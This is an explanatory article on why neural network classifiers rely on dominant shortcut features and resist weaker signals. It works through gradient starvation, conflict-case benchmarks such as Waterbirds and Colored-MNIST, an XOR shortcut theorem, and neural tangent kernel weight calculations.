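# Strong feature priors in neural network classifiers and their resistance to weaker signals

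## What a strong prior means in a trained classifier

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or passages of text, into categories. Its sorting rule comes from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels on a collection of examples. The resulting rule may use any property of the inputs that helped with the match. Such a property is called a feature, and it may not be one the designers had in mind. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) give the example of a network that recognises ducks by the lakes and streams behind them.

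The water is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label only in the training data. The core feature is the bird's appearance, which defines the label everywhere. In a photograph of a duck on a lawn, the background and the bird indicate different labels, and networks tend to follow whichever feature dominated their training, even against considerable contrary evidence. Researchers have proposed three explanations for this resistance. The network may never learn the weaker features, it may learn them but give them too little weight, or the ranking of features may already be settled before training begins. Judging these explanations requires knowing when the resistance is a fault, which takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

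### From features to a label

Suppose an office scans its post and trains a network to sort the scans into invoices and personal letters, which arrive in equal numbers. The layers of the network compute features from the pixels. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products and a constant, and the sum is the score, z. With the usual training objective for two categories, the score stands for log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by that of the other:

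z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and therefore p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where p is the probability that the network assigns to "invoice". Zero means an even split; above zero the label is "invoice", below zero it is "letter". With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a probability of 0.73, three nats to 0.95.

The label omits most of this information. Scores of 0.1 and 9 both produce "invoice", but one weak piece of contrary evidence could reverse a score of 0.1 and would barely lower a score of 9. A flip is a change in the predicted label caused by adding or strengthening a feature that supports the opposing label.

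Nearly all invoices in this office are typed and nearly all personal letters are handwritten, so the script indicates the right pile for 95 of every 100 scans. A feature's prevalence is the share of training examples in which it is present and indicates the correct label, which for the script is 95%. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data. The script's predictivity is also 95%, because every scan is either typed or handwritten. The two quantities differ for the words "payment due". If these words appear in one invoice out of ten and in no letters, they are perfectly predictive when present, but their prevalence is only 5% of all scans.

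Availability is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input, regardless of how predictive the feature is. Script is highly available because it marks every line and is visible even in a blurred scan, whereas the network must in effect read the text to use "payment due". Strength is how far a feature moves the network's internal activity or output when it is present. One could measure the strength of script by retyping a handwritten letter word for word and noting the change in log-odds. Strength need not match predictivity, which is a property of the data rather than of the trained network.

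The evaluation distribution is the range of inputs used to score the trained network. It may resemble the training mail, or it may come from an office whose correspondents all type their letters. A typed personal letter is a conflict case, an input in which two features suggest different labels.

Terms and definitions vary between papers. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, compares predictivity with availability, and defines availability as whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, by Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), calls predictivity "predictability" and measures availability by how closely a labelling lines up with the directions in which a network learns fastest.

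### Three senses of "prior"

In statistics, a classifier's prior is the base rate of each class. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) expresses Bayes' rule for two classes as a sum, in which the log-odds after seeing an input equal the prior log-odds plus the weight of evidence. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of the input's probability under one class to its probability under the other. Practitioners usually take the prior from the class proportions in the training set. If nine in ten training scans were invoices, the prior would add ln 9, or 2.20 nats, to every scan's log-odds of being an invoice, whatever the scan contained.

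Theorists also speak of a prior that a network has before training. Each setting of the weights computes some function, and according to the theoretical work that Scimeca and colleagues build on, exponentially more settings compute simple functions than complex ones. An untrained network is therefore biased towards simple rules.

The subject here is the learned default, which is the answer a trained network gives based on its dominant features unless other features overturn it. For the office network, the learned default is "invoice" on typed pages and "letter" on handwritten ones. This default is a prior only by analogy, because Noé and colleagues define a prior as belief based on everything except the current input. Whether a page is typed or handwritten is part of the input, so strictly speaking it counts as evidence.

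The analogy is tempting because of how evidence adds up. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), following the statistician I. J. Good, gives the rule: two pieces of evidence together weigh as much as the first alone plus the second given the first. Once the script has moved the log-odds to some value, the weight of the wording is added to that value, just as it would be added to a base rate. One practical difference is that an engineer can correct a wrong base rate by adding a constant to every score. This doesn't work for a learned default, because its sign changes with the input.

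### A conflict in numbers

Suppose the strong feature is typescript, which appears in 95% of invoices and 5% of letters, and a weak feature is a sheet folded in thirds, which appears in 40% of invoices and 60% of letters. The classes are equally common, and the two features are independent within each class. The log-odds are then the sum of one term per feature and a constant for the base rates, as *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) demonstrates for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that assumes this independence. Here the constant is ln 1, which is zero.

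A typed page contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94 nats towards "invoice", and the fold contributes ln(0.60/0.40) = ln 1.5 = 0.41 nats towards "letter". A typed, folded sheet therefore has log-odds of 2.54 in favour of "invoice", or a probability of about 0.93.

Counting cases gives the same answer. The script is right and the fold wrong in 38% of scans (0.95 × 0.40), and the reverse is true in 3% (0.05 × 0.60). The two therefore disagree in 41 scans out of 100, and the script is right in 38 of those 41.

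More weak features of the same kind, all independent and all pointing to "letter", wear the default down slowly:

| Weak features opposing a typed page | Log-odds for "invoice" (nats) | Probability of "invoice" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2.54 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 8 | −0.30 | 0.43 |

The label flips at the eighth sign if the signs are independent. By Good's rule, each further sign adds only the evidence that the earlier ones did not already provide, so eight signs that always occur together would contribute 0.41 nats in total, and the label would not change.

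### Warranted and excess resistance

Keeping the label "invoice" against seven weak signs is correct as long as the new mail resembles the old. A classifier that switched to "letter" as soon as it detected a fold would be right in 3 of the 41 conflict cases, while one that kept "invoice" would be right in 38. Resistance to weaker signals is warranted when it is proportional to the evidence.

However, training may give a feature more weight than its predictivity warrants. Suppose it gave the script a weight of 5 nats when the data support only 2.94. It would then take thirteen opposing weak features to change the network's classification, and the network would be wrong about most typed pages with eight to twelve of them, even on this office's own post. This is excess resistance, a defect of the network.

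The correlation may also break. Suppose that in the new office half the invoices and half the letters are typed, while folds occur as before. The script is then no evidence of whether a page is an invoice or a letter. A network with the right weight for the old post still assigns 93% to "invoice" on a typed, folded page, but about 40% of such pages are invoices. The weight was correct for the training data, and the error comes from a change that nothing in those data indicated.

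We cannot use a network's log-odds to separate these cases. Noé and colleagues point out that a log-likelihood ratio from a model that misdescribes the data is not a proper weight of evidence, and that modern networks tend to make overconfident predictions. Hermann and colleagues supply the outside standard we need by generating artificial data from two known features, a shortcut and a core feature, so that they can compute the statistically optimal classifier. They run the trained network over a grid of combinations of the two features and define its reliance as its alignment with the shortcut minus its alignment with the core feature. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance. The subtraction is needed because even the optimal classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree when the two features are correlated.

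### The two-by-two conflict test

For most real data nobody knows the optimal classifier, so researchers use a simpler test. With the office's post, they would sort the pages into a grid by appearance (typed or handwritten) and wording (invoice or letter). They would train the network only on the two cells where the features agree, typed invoices and handwritten letters, and then score it on the two cells where they conflict, handwritten invoices and typed letters.

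The conflict cells can show whether the network uses script or wording, because rules based on each feature give opposite answers there. The two rules give the same answers on the agreeing cells, so scores on those cells can't distinguish them. Both conflict cells are necessary because a network that always answered "invoice" would seem to follow the script on one and the wording on the other.

Scimeca and colleagues extend the design to several features at once. They call the cells where all features agree on the label diagonal and the rest off-diagonal. In their illustration, colour, shape and size each predict one of three labels. For an off-diagonal picture of a small blue triangle, each feature predicts a different label, so the network's answer shows which feature it used. They also prove that a network that relies only on one feature scores exactly 1/L on any other, averaged over all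 cells, where L is the number of values each feature takes. In a two-by-two grid, that is 50%.

When the two features always agree in training, each has a predictivity of 100%, and the training examples give no reason to prefer either on a conflict case. Testing on conflict cases then shows which feature the network follows, but not that following it is a mistake. The standard benchmarks avoid this problem by including a small share of conflict cases in training, labeled by the core feature. The agreeing examples form the majority group and the conflicting ones form the minority group.

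Waterbirds is the best known of these benchmarks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, with ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, while the validation and test sets split each kind evenly between land and water. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on other images, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted by their training proportions, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%.

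The Waterbirds training set has far more landbirds than waterbirds. Of its 4,795 images, only 56 belong to the smallest group, waterbirds on land. Those 56 are about 5% of the waterbirds, so waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the images. For a waterbird on land, this base rate adds roughly 1.2 nats towards the wrong answer, on top of the 2.94 from the background. For a landbird on water, the base rate favors the right answer and partly offsets the background. A low score on the smallest group therefore reflects both a learned reliance on the background and the class base rate.

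A low minority score does not by itself show excess resistance either, because the background no longer predicts the label in the balanced test set. Hermann and colleagues come closer to isolating the excess. They drew training sets from Waterbirds, with the bird's predictivity fixed at 0.99 and the background's varied, and trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on each. If bird and background err independently, the bird provides ln 99, or 4.60 nats, of evidence and should outweigh any less predictive background. Yet as the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflict cases fell far more steeply than it would for an optimal classifier, so the training data do not justify all of the resistance on Waterbirds.

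Colored-MNIST applies the same design to handwritten digits. In the version that Lim and colleagues use, the network must separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the training set, 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones are red, and the rest are blue. In the test set, colour and digit are unrelated. Both benchmarks remain in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on each, and on a Waterbirds set with corrected labels. Because the original Waterbirds labels contain errors, small differences in scores on the uncorrected set deserve some caution.

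An older dataset, also called Colored-MNIST, supports a different conclusion. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) and deliberately made colour a better predictor of the training labels than the digit's shape. *Fishr* (2021) reports that colour matches the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set. A random quarter of the labels are flipped, so a classifier using the digit alone can reach at most 75% accuracy. Averaged over the two training sets, colour provides about 1.73 nats of evidence for the label and the digit 1.10, so an optimal classifier for the pooled training data would follow colour whenever the two conflict. Ordinary training produces a network that classifies mainly by colour and scores below chance on the test set, but its resistance to the digit's shape was justified until the correlation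 reversed.

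## First view: dominant features stop weaker ones from being learned

The first explanation is that the resistance arises during training. A network learns common, strongly marked features early, and once these account for the labels, little error remains to drive the learning of others. On this view, weaker features cannot override the network's learned default because the network has barely learned them.

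### The order of learning

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) derives the order of learning exactly for deep linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and the result by another, with no nonlinear step in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes how the network learns it. The paper's network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as being able to fly. Training starts from weights close to zero and reduces the squared error in small steps.

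In this setting, the correlations between inputs and outputs drive learning. The singular value decomposition splits the matrix of correlations into independent patterns called modes. If the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates animals from plants and another separates the bird from the fish. Each mode has a singular value, s, which measures how much of the correlation it accounts for and which Saxe and colleagues call the mode's strength. This is a property of the training data, unlike the strength defined earlier, which is a property of the trained network.

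If the network starts with a small amount a₀ of a mode, the amount it has learned by time t is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The curve is sigmoidal, or S-shaped. Each layer's update is proportional to the weights in the other layer, so growth is slow while both are small. It then accelerates, and levels off at s when no error remains. The time needed to come within a small distance ε of s is approximately

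t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε).

Apart from the logarithm, learning time is therefore inversely proportional to the singular value.

If two modes with singular values of 0.9 and 0.1 both start at 0.001, and ε is also 0.001, the network learns the stronger mode in about 7.6τ and the weaker one in about 46τ, six times as long. The ratio approaches nine as the starting weights shrink. At 7.6τ the weaker mode has reached only 4% of its final value, so a network whose training stopped then would have learned almost none of it. This long delay comes from depth, since in a network with a single matrix the learning time is τ·ln(s/ε), which is 6.8τ for the stronger mode and 4.6τ for the weaker one.

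Prevalence and strength both raise the singular value. Each entry in the correlation matrix is an average, over the training examples, of an input multiplied by an output. Suppose a feature always indicates the right label, appears in a share q of the examples, and adds a signal of size m to the input whenever it is present. It contributes q × m to the average. A feature of size 1 contributes 0.9 if it appears in 90% of examples and 0.1 if it appears in 10%. A feature of size 1/9 that appears in 90% of examples also contributes 0.1. This is only a guide, since the exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. However, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, obtained a similar product for a nonlinear network. The time their network needs to reach a given confidence on a class is inversely proportional to the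 product of the class's frequency and the length of its input vector. Their proof assumes all examples in a class are identical.

Noise can prevent a network from learning a weak pattern. Saxe and colleagues considered a group of items that share a set of properties, hidden among many unrelated items and properties. They defined the group's coherence as the number of its items times the number of its shared properties, divided by the square root of the product of the total number of items and the total number of properties, and multiplied by a signal-to-noise ratio. If the coherence is one or less, the network does not learn the group at all. This threshold is low enough for a small group to pass. With a signal-to-noise ratio of one, a group of 40 items sharing 40 properties, among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, has a coherence of 1.26.

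Without such noise, every mode eventually reaches its full value. Each grows according to its own singular value, and a strong mode does not slow a weak one. The order of learning can therefore explain why a network ignores a weak feature when training stops early, but not why it would still ignore that feature when trained until almost no error remains.

### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on logistic loss rather than squared error, and logistic loss links the features together. Define an example's margin as the log-odds the network assigns to its correct label. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), and the size of its gradient with respect to the score is

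σ(−margin) = 1 / (1 + e^margin),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Training multiplies the example's contribution to every weight update by this number. An example that the network already classifies confidently therefore contributes little to the learning of any feature it contains.

In the example of the office that sorts its post, every invoice starts with a margin of zero and a gradient of 0.5. Nearly all invoices contain typed text, so the weight for that feature grows fastest. Once typed text alone gives these invoices a margin of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98, their gradient falls to about 0.018. A typed invoice containing the words "payment due" then contributes 28 times less to the learning of those words than it did at the start, and at a margin of 8 it contributes about 1,500 times less. The words are still as predictive,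 but learning them would reduce the network's loss very little.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation and proved a limit on how much a network learns from the weaker feature. In their setting, a strong feature appears in every example of a class, and a second feature appears in a fraction q of them. Neither appears in the other class, so either feature identifies the class when present. If training stops once the network reaches a chosen confidence on every example of the class, the log-odds from the second feature alone are at most q times the log-odds from the first.

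Suppose every invoice is typed, no letter is typed, and training stops at 99.99% confidence, or log-odds of 9.21 nats. "Payment due", which appears in one invoice out of ten, could then contribute at most 0.92 nats. A handwritten page with those words would get at most a 0.72 probability of being an invoice, even though no letter in the training set contains them. If the words appeared in only one invoice out of a hundred, the limit would be 0.52, which is close to chance.

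*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) formally defines the effect. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper analyses a very wide network, whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights, trained on two classes with logistic loss and a penalty on large weights. It defines a feature as a direction found by singular value decomposition of the network's sensitivity to its weights. The feature's strength is the corresponding singular value, which is closely related to the kernel eigenvalues used in the second view.

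They proved that, for two features, starvation occurs when one is stronger than the other and the training examples mix them slightly. The mixing matters because learning one feature reduces the gradient for the other only if an example's margin depends on both. In a numerical illustration with two training examples, they fixed the second feature's strength at 2 and raised the first's from 2 to 6. The final response to the first feature rose and the response to the second fell.

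The theorem shows that the response is smaller, not that it is zero. Without a penalty on large weights, the gradient of a correctly classified example never vanishes, so some pressure to learn the weaker feature always remains, though it may be too weak to matter in practice. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the clouds slightly to open a narrow gap between them, the network learned an almost straight boundary that used mainly the horizontal coordinate. Longer training did not restore the curve, and neither did several standard remedies, such as weight decay and dropout.

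Pezeshki and colleagues also borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can predict every move by learning the arrows. The positions contain the information needed to learn chess, but once the network has learned the arrows, it has no error left to reduce. They argue that the problem is that the network fails to learn chess, not that it learns the arrows, which is the strongest form of this view.

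### Evidence from trained classifiers

Tachet des Combes and colleagues built a simple version of the red arrows from photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, then trained a standard network on the result. It classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the untouched ones. They concluded that the network had not learned finer features such as whiskers. This does not quite follow, because untouched photographs also vary in brightness, and a network that had learned about whiskers but gave brightness much more weight could fail in the same way.

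The main experiment in *Gradient Starvation* uses the Colored-MNIST data from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test set. A rule based on colour alone would score 85% on the pooled training data and 10% on the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% and 23.7%.

Pezeshki and colleagues then penalised large scores instead of large weights, a method they call spectral decoupling. This penalty limits how much the network can reduce its loss by becoming more confident in predictions based on colour, so learning another feature helps more by comparison. In their linearised theory, the penalty removes the coupling between features. Training accuracy fell to 70.0% and test accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images.

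To find out what had changed, Pezeshki and colleagues erased the digits and left only the colour. Both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour rule, but only the ordinary network was completely certain of its answers. When the digits were present, the ordinary network scored 23.9% and the decoupled one 67.2%. They infer that the decoupled network had learned the digit's shape as well as its colour.

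The same figures suggest that the ordinary network had also learned something about shape, since restoring the digits raised its accuracy by more than 14 points. It may have learned shape only weakly, or it may have learned a usable shape feature that colour outweighed. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because a penalty that only reduced the weight on colour would also let an existing shape feature determine more predictions. The settings for all the methods compared were also chosen using the test set, and Pezeshki and colleagues caution against reading the scores as more than a probe of what the networks rely on.

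They found a similar improvement on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to separate blond from dark hair. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 94.6%, but only 40.4% on blond men. A variant of spectral decoupling raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy by three points. The researchers chose the variant's four adjustable settings to get the best result on the worst group. The improvement therefore shows that limiting confidence can help a great deal when someone knows which group to check.

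*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measures gradients directly in models that combine images with other data about items linked in a graph. When all the data served one shared objective, the gradient for the image component, the weaker source, spiked early and then faded. Adding a separate auxiliary objective sustained the gradient. Gradient starvation should produce this early fading, although a small gradient alone cannot show how much the component had already learned.

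*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that its image classifiers relied on a few low-frequency components, the gradual variations across an image, even though the many high-frequency components, which carry fine detail, were better predictors. The paper links this reliance to gradient starvation.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the argument to transformers, the networks behind most language models. If the loss curves much more sharply in the directions that encode grammar than in those that encode meaning, the grammatical directions dominate each update. The paper calls this starvation, but its proof uses a quadratic approximation of the loss, under which progress in one direction does not reduce the gradient in another. The proof therefore supports a delay like the one Saxe and colleagues described, rather than the coupling that Pezeshki and colleagues'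 account requires.

### A shortcut in competition with XOR

Real networks can form new features during training, an important ability that the linearised theory leaves out. In June, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a shortcut can suppress a better feature in a network with this ability.

Each input in the data is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (the majority group) and the opposite of the label in the remaining fraction λ (the minority group). The other numbers are noise.

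The XOR of the first two numbers always gives the correct label, so its predictivity is 100%, compared with 1 − λ for the shortcut. But the shortcut is far more available, because a network can read it from a single number, whereas neither of the first two numbers alone provides any information about the label.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative. Training adjusts both layers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step. Earlier work by Margalit Glasgow had established that such a network can learn XOR, in the absence of a shortcut, from a number of examples only slightly larger than d. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow each neuron's weights on XOR, on the shortcut and on the noise through three phases:

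- **Alignment (phase Ia).** In a very short opening phase, each neuron's shortcut weight comes to have the same sign as its output weight. The number of steps is of order √(log d / d) / η, where η is the learning rate.
- **Rapid growth (phase Ib).** Once the signs match, every update increases the shortcut weight in proportion to its current size, so it grows exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but part of their update is smaller by a factor of √d, which leaves them far behind. After about (log log d) / η steps, the network's answers match the shortcut on nearly all inputs.
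- **Suppression (phase II).** This phase takes up most of the training. The margin is now about +γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples, where γ is the average squared shortcut weight. The growth of the shortcut slows as γ increases, while the growth rate of the XOR weights shrinks roughly as e^(−γ).

During the last phase, the change in a shortcut weight w at each step is approximately

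η · w · (1 − λ − σ(γ)).

The shortcut keeps growing while σ(γ) is below 1 − λ. Logistic loss suppresses XOR in the same way as before, because confident majority examples contribute almost nothing to the updates.

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), where C is a large constant, the trained network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. This holds even with about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

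The result depends on the strong assumption that the minority share λ, the fraction of conflict cases, is much smaller than 1/log d. This share must therefore shrink towards zero as the dimension d grows, so a dataset with 5% conflict cases at every dimension does not satisfy the assumption. Without it, the shortcut would stop growing before the proof is complete. The first two phases do not need the assumption, so the shortcut gains its early lead even when the minority share is constant. The proof also places conditions on the network's width, starting weights, learning rate and batch size.

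LaBonte and Muthukumar illustrated the phases with a simulation that used ten neurons, a dimension of 100, a minority share of 0.1 and batches of 5,000 examples. The shortcut weights grew exponentially and then more slowly, while the XOR weights stayed small.

### When conflict cases remain common

With a constant minority share, the shortcut weight stops growing when σ(γ) = 1 − λ, which means that

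γ = ln((1 − λ) / λ).

This is the weight of evidence the data provide for the shortcut. When 5% of cases are conflict cases, it is 2.94 nats, the same as for typescript in the office. A network that could use only the shortcut would therefore weight it correctly. Its resistance on conflict cases is excessive only because it lacks the better feature, XOR.

At this point the minority examples have large negative margins, so their gradients are close to one. Although they are rare, they provide half of the remaining gradient for learning XOR. The average gradient for XOR over both groups is 2λ(1 − λ). With λ = 0.1 it is 0.18, less than a threefold reduction from the initial 0.5. A 28-fold reduction therefore requires minority examples to be very rare or absent.

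LaBonte and Muthukumar used these quantities to estimate how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut in a simplified model of a single neuron. If the shortcut weight starts at its resting value √γ and the XOR weight at a small value w₀, the time is

τ* = ln(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ),

measured in training steps multiplied by the learning rate. For w₀ = 0.001, the formula gives these values:

| Minority share λ | Resting margin γ (nats) | Gradient left for XOR | Time until XOR overtakes |
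|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.18 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.095 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.020 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.0020 | 571 |

The simulations with larger minority shares agree with this qualitatively. The shortcut weights rose and then declined, and several neurons began to learn XOR at around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly but kept the shortcut. It had split into two subnetworks, in which neurons with large XOR weights had small shortcut weights and vice versa. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary and leave a proof for the full network open.

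The formula gives a finite learning time for any constant minority share, including the 0.1 used in the simulation where XOR stayed suppressed. If the simplified model is right, the network in that simulation would have learned XOR had training continued long enough.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also differs from those trained on real benchmarks because it receives new examples at every step. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues saw the same 56 waterbirds on land repeatedly until it classified them all correctly. A network can do this by memorising individual images, which removes the gradient from the conflict cases before the network has learned what a waterbird looks like. The theorem does not cover memorisation, deeper networks or several shortcuts at once.

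### What the trained network should contain

If starvation fully explains the resistance, the trained network should represent the weaker feature weakly or not at all. Researchers can test this with a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on the network's internal activations to find out what information they contain. A probe for the weaker feature should do little better than it would on an untrained network of the same design. Adding the feature to an input should barely change the log-odds, even when the dominant feature is absent. Retraining only the last layer should not increase the feature's influence much either, because that layer can only reweight what the earlier layers compute.

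The deficit should be greatest when the dominant feature is right in every training example, and should shrink with more conflict cases or longer training. The two subnetworks in the simulations fit poorly with the simplest form of this view, since XOR was present in those networks even though the shortcut persisted. LaBonte and Muthukumar take the split as support for methods that retrain only the last layer, which assume that the network has already learned the weaker feature but gives it too little weight.

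## Second view: weaker features are learned but given too little weight

On the second view, the trained network has learned the weaker feature, but the dominant feature contributes so much more to the score that the weaker one seldom changes the label. Unlike gradient starvation, this imbalance is part of the solution that training approaches, so more training doesn't remove it. Lim and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to calculate that solution for linear networks.

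### The neural tangent kernel

A training step on one example also changes the network's scores on others. If the network corrects its score for one typed invoice, the scores of other typed pages tend to rise too. The neural tangent kernel measures this spillover. For two inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where f is the network's score and ∇f lists how fast the score changes with each weight. With squared error, a small training step on x′ moves the score of x by the learning rate times K(x, x′) times the error on x′. In a linear model the score is w · x, so ∇f(x) is x itself and the kernel is the dot product x · x′.

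Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It generally changes as the weights change, but they proved that it stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates this result. A fixed kernel makes training easy to calculate. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of scores that training corrects independently, and the error along each shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the pattern's eigenvalue and t the training time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

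### Common and rare clusters

Lim and colleagues assume that the training data form clusters, each with a bell-shaped distribution around its mean. For example, an office's scans might be 45% invoices with a printed price table, 5% invoices with a company stamp, 45% letters in handwriting, and 5% letters with a drawing. Invoices are labeled +1 and letters −1. The four cluster means are orthogonal, so each marking has its own direction in the input.

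Let p be a cluster's share of the data, m the length of its mean, and s the variance of every cluster in every direction. Each marking occurs in only one class, so p is its prevalence. When the directions are uncorrelated, the weight that minimises squared error along a direction v is the average of the label times x · v, divided by the average of (x · v)². For an invoice cluster whose mean lies along v, the numerator is pm, because the other clusters average zero in that direction. In the denominator, the cluster's mean adds pm² and the scatter of all the examples adds s. The weight is therefore

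w = pm / (s + pm²),

with a minus sign for letters. The denominator is also the eigenvalue for this direction, λ = s + pm². At the cluster's own mean the feature contributes w times m to the score, which is

pm² / (s + pm²) = 1 − s/λ.

This contribution is the feature's strength in the sense defined earlier. With s = 0.25, the formulas give these values:

| Cluster | p | m | Eigenvalue | Weight | Contribution at own mean |
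|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.45 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Common, twice as long | 0.45 | 2 | 2.05 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

A scan with both a price table and a drawing is a conflict case. Its score is 0.64 − 0.17, or about 0.48, so the label is "invoice". The drawing would have to be 3.9 times as strong to change the label. Part of this resistance is warranted, since price tables are nine times as common as drawings. A classifier with access to the true clusters would also label the scan "invoice", but the label would change once the drawing was about 1.5 times as strong. The excess resistance arises because a linear network can only add up weighted features.

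If the price table is twice as strongly marked, its weight falls but its contribution rises to 0.88, and the drawing must be 5.3 times as strong. Lim and colleagues list the falling weight as a limitation, because a feature with a large eigenvalue may not have a large weight. The contribution avoids this problem as long as the variance is the same everywhere and the means are orthogonal, because the feature with the larger eigenvalue then also contributes more at its own mean.

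### Why variance matters

The imbalance depends on the scatter within clusters. With m = 1 and the same two shares, it changes with s as follows:

| Variance s | Common contribution | Rare contribution | Ratio of contributions | Ratio of learning speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 7.7 |
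| approaching 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

A weight on the drawing's direction improves the score of the 5% of scans that have a drawing, but it adds noise to the score of every scan. Minimizing squared error means trading off the improvement against the noise, so a rare feature gets a small weight. Without scatter, the weight adds no noise, and the network fits both clusters fully.

The last two columns move in opposite directions. When the clusters are tight, the network learns the rare feature nine times more slowly but eventually gives it equal influence. It learns both features at similar speeds when the clusters are widely scattered, but the rare one stays weak. Slow learning and low final weight are separate effects, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Jain, Nobahari and Baratin (2024) similarly found in *Bias in Motion* that different properties of the groups in a dataset drive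 a linear classifier's bias at different stages of training.

At s = 0.25, the learned weights classify about 91% of the common clusters correctly and 64% of the rare ones. Equal weights would classify 84% of each correctly. The learned weights are more accurate on mail like the training mail (89% against 84%) and less accurate when the four kinds of mail are equally frequent (78% against 84%).

Orthogonal means are a simplification, because in a benchmark such as Waterbirds the minority examples share the background of the opposite class. The effect also occurs without this simplification. Suppose a scan's script has a value of ±1 and its wording ±0.5, the two agree in 90% of scans, the wording defines the label, and the variance s is again 0.25. Least squares then gives contributions of 0.43 for script and 0.33 for wording, so the network follows the script when the two conflict. The optimal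 classifier would also follow the script, but only by a narrow margin. As the variance approaches zero, the script's contribution falls to zero and the wording's rises to one.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, found a related result for linear regression. In their setup, the label depends on a core feature plus random noise, while a second feature is only correlated with the core one. Plain least squares produced no reliance on the second feature on average, but adding a ridge penalty, a loss term proportional to the squared weights, made the reliance positive. In the formula for w, the variance s appears where a ridge penalty would, and it shrinks the weights of rare features more than those of common ones.

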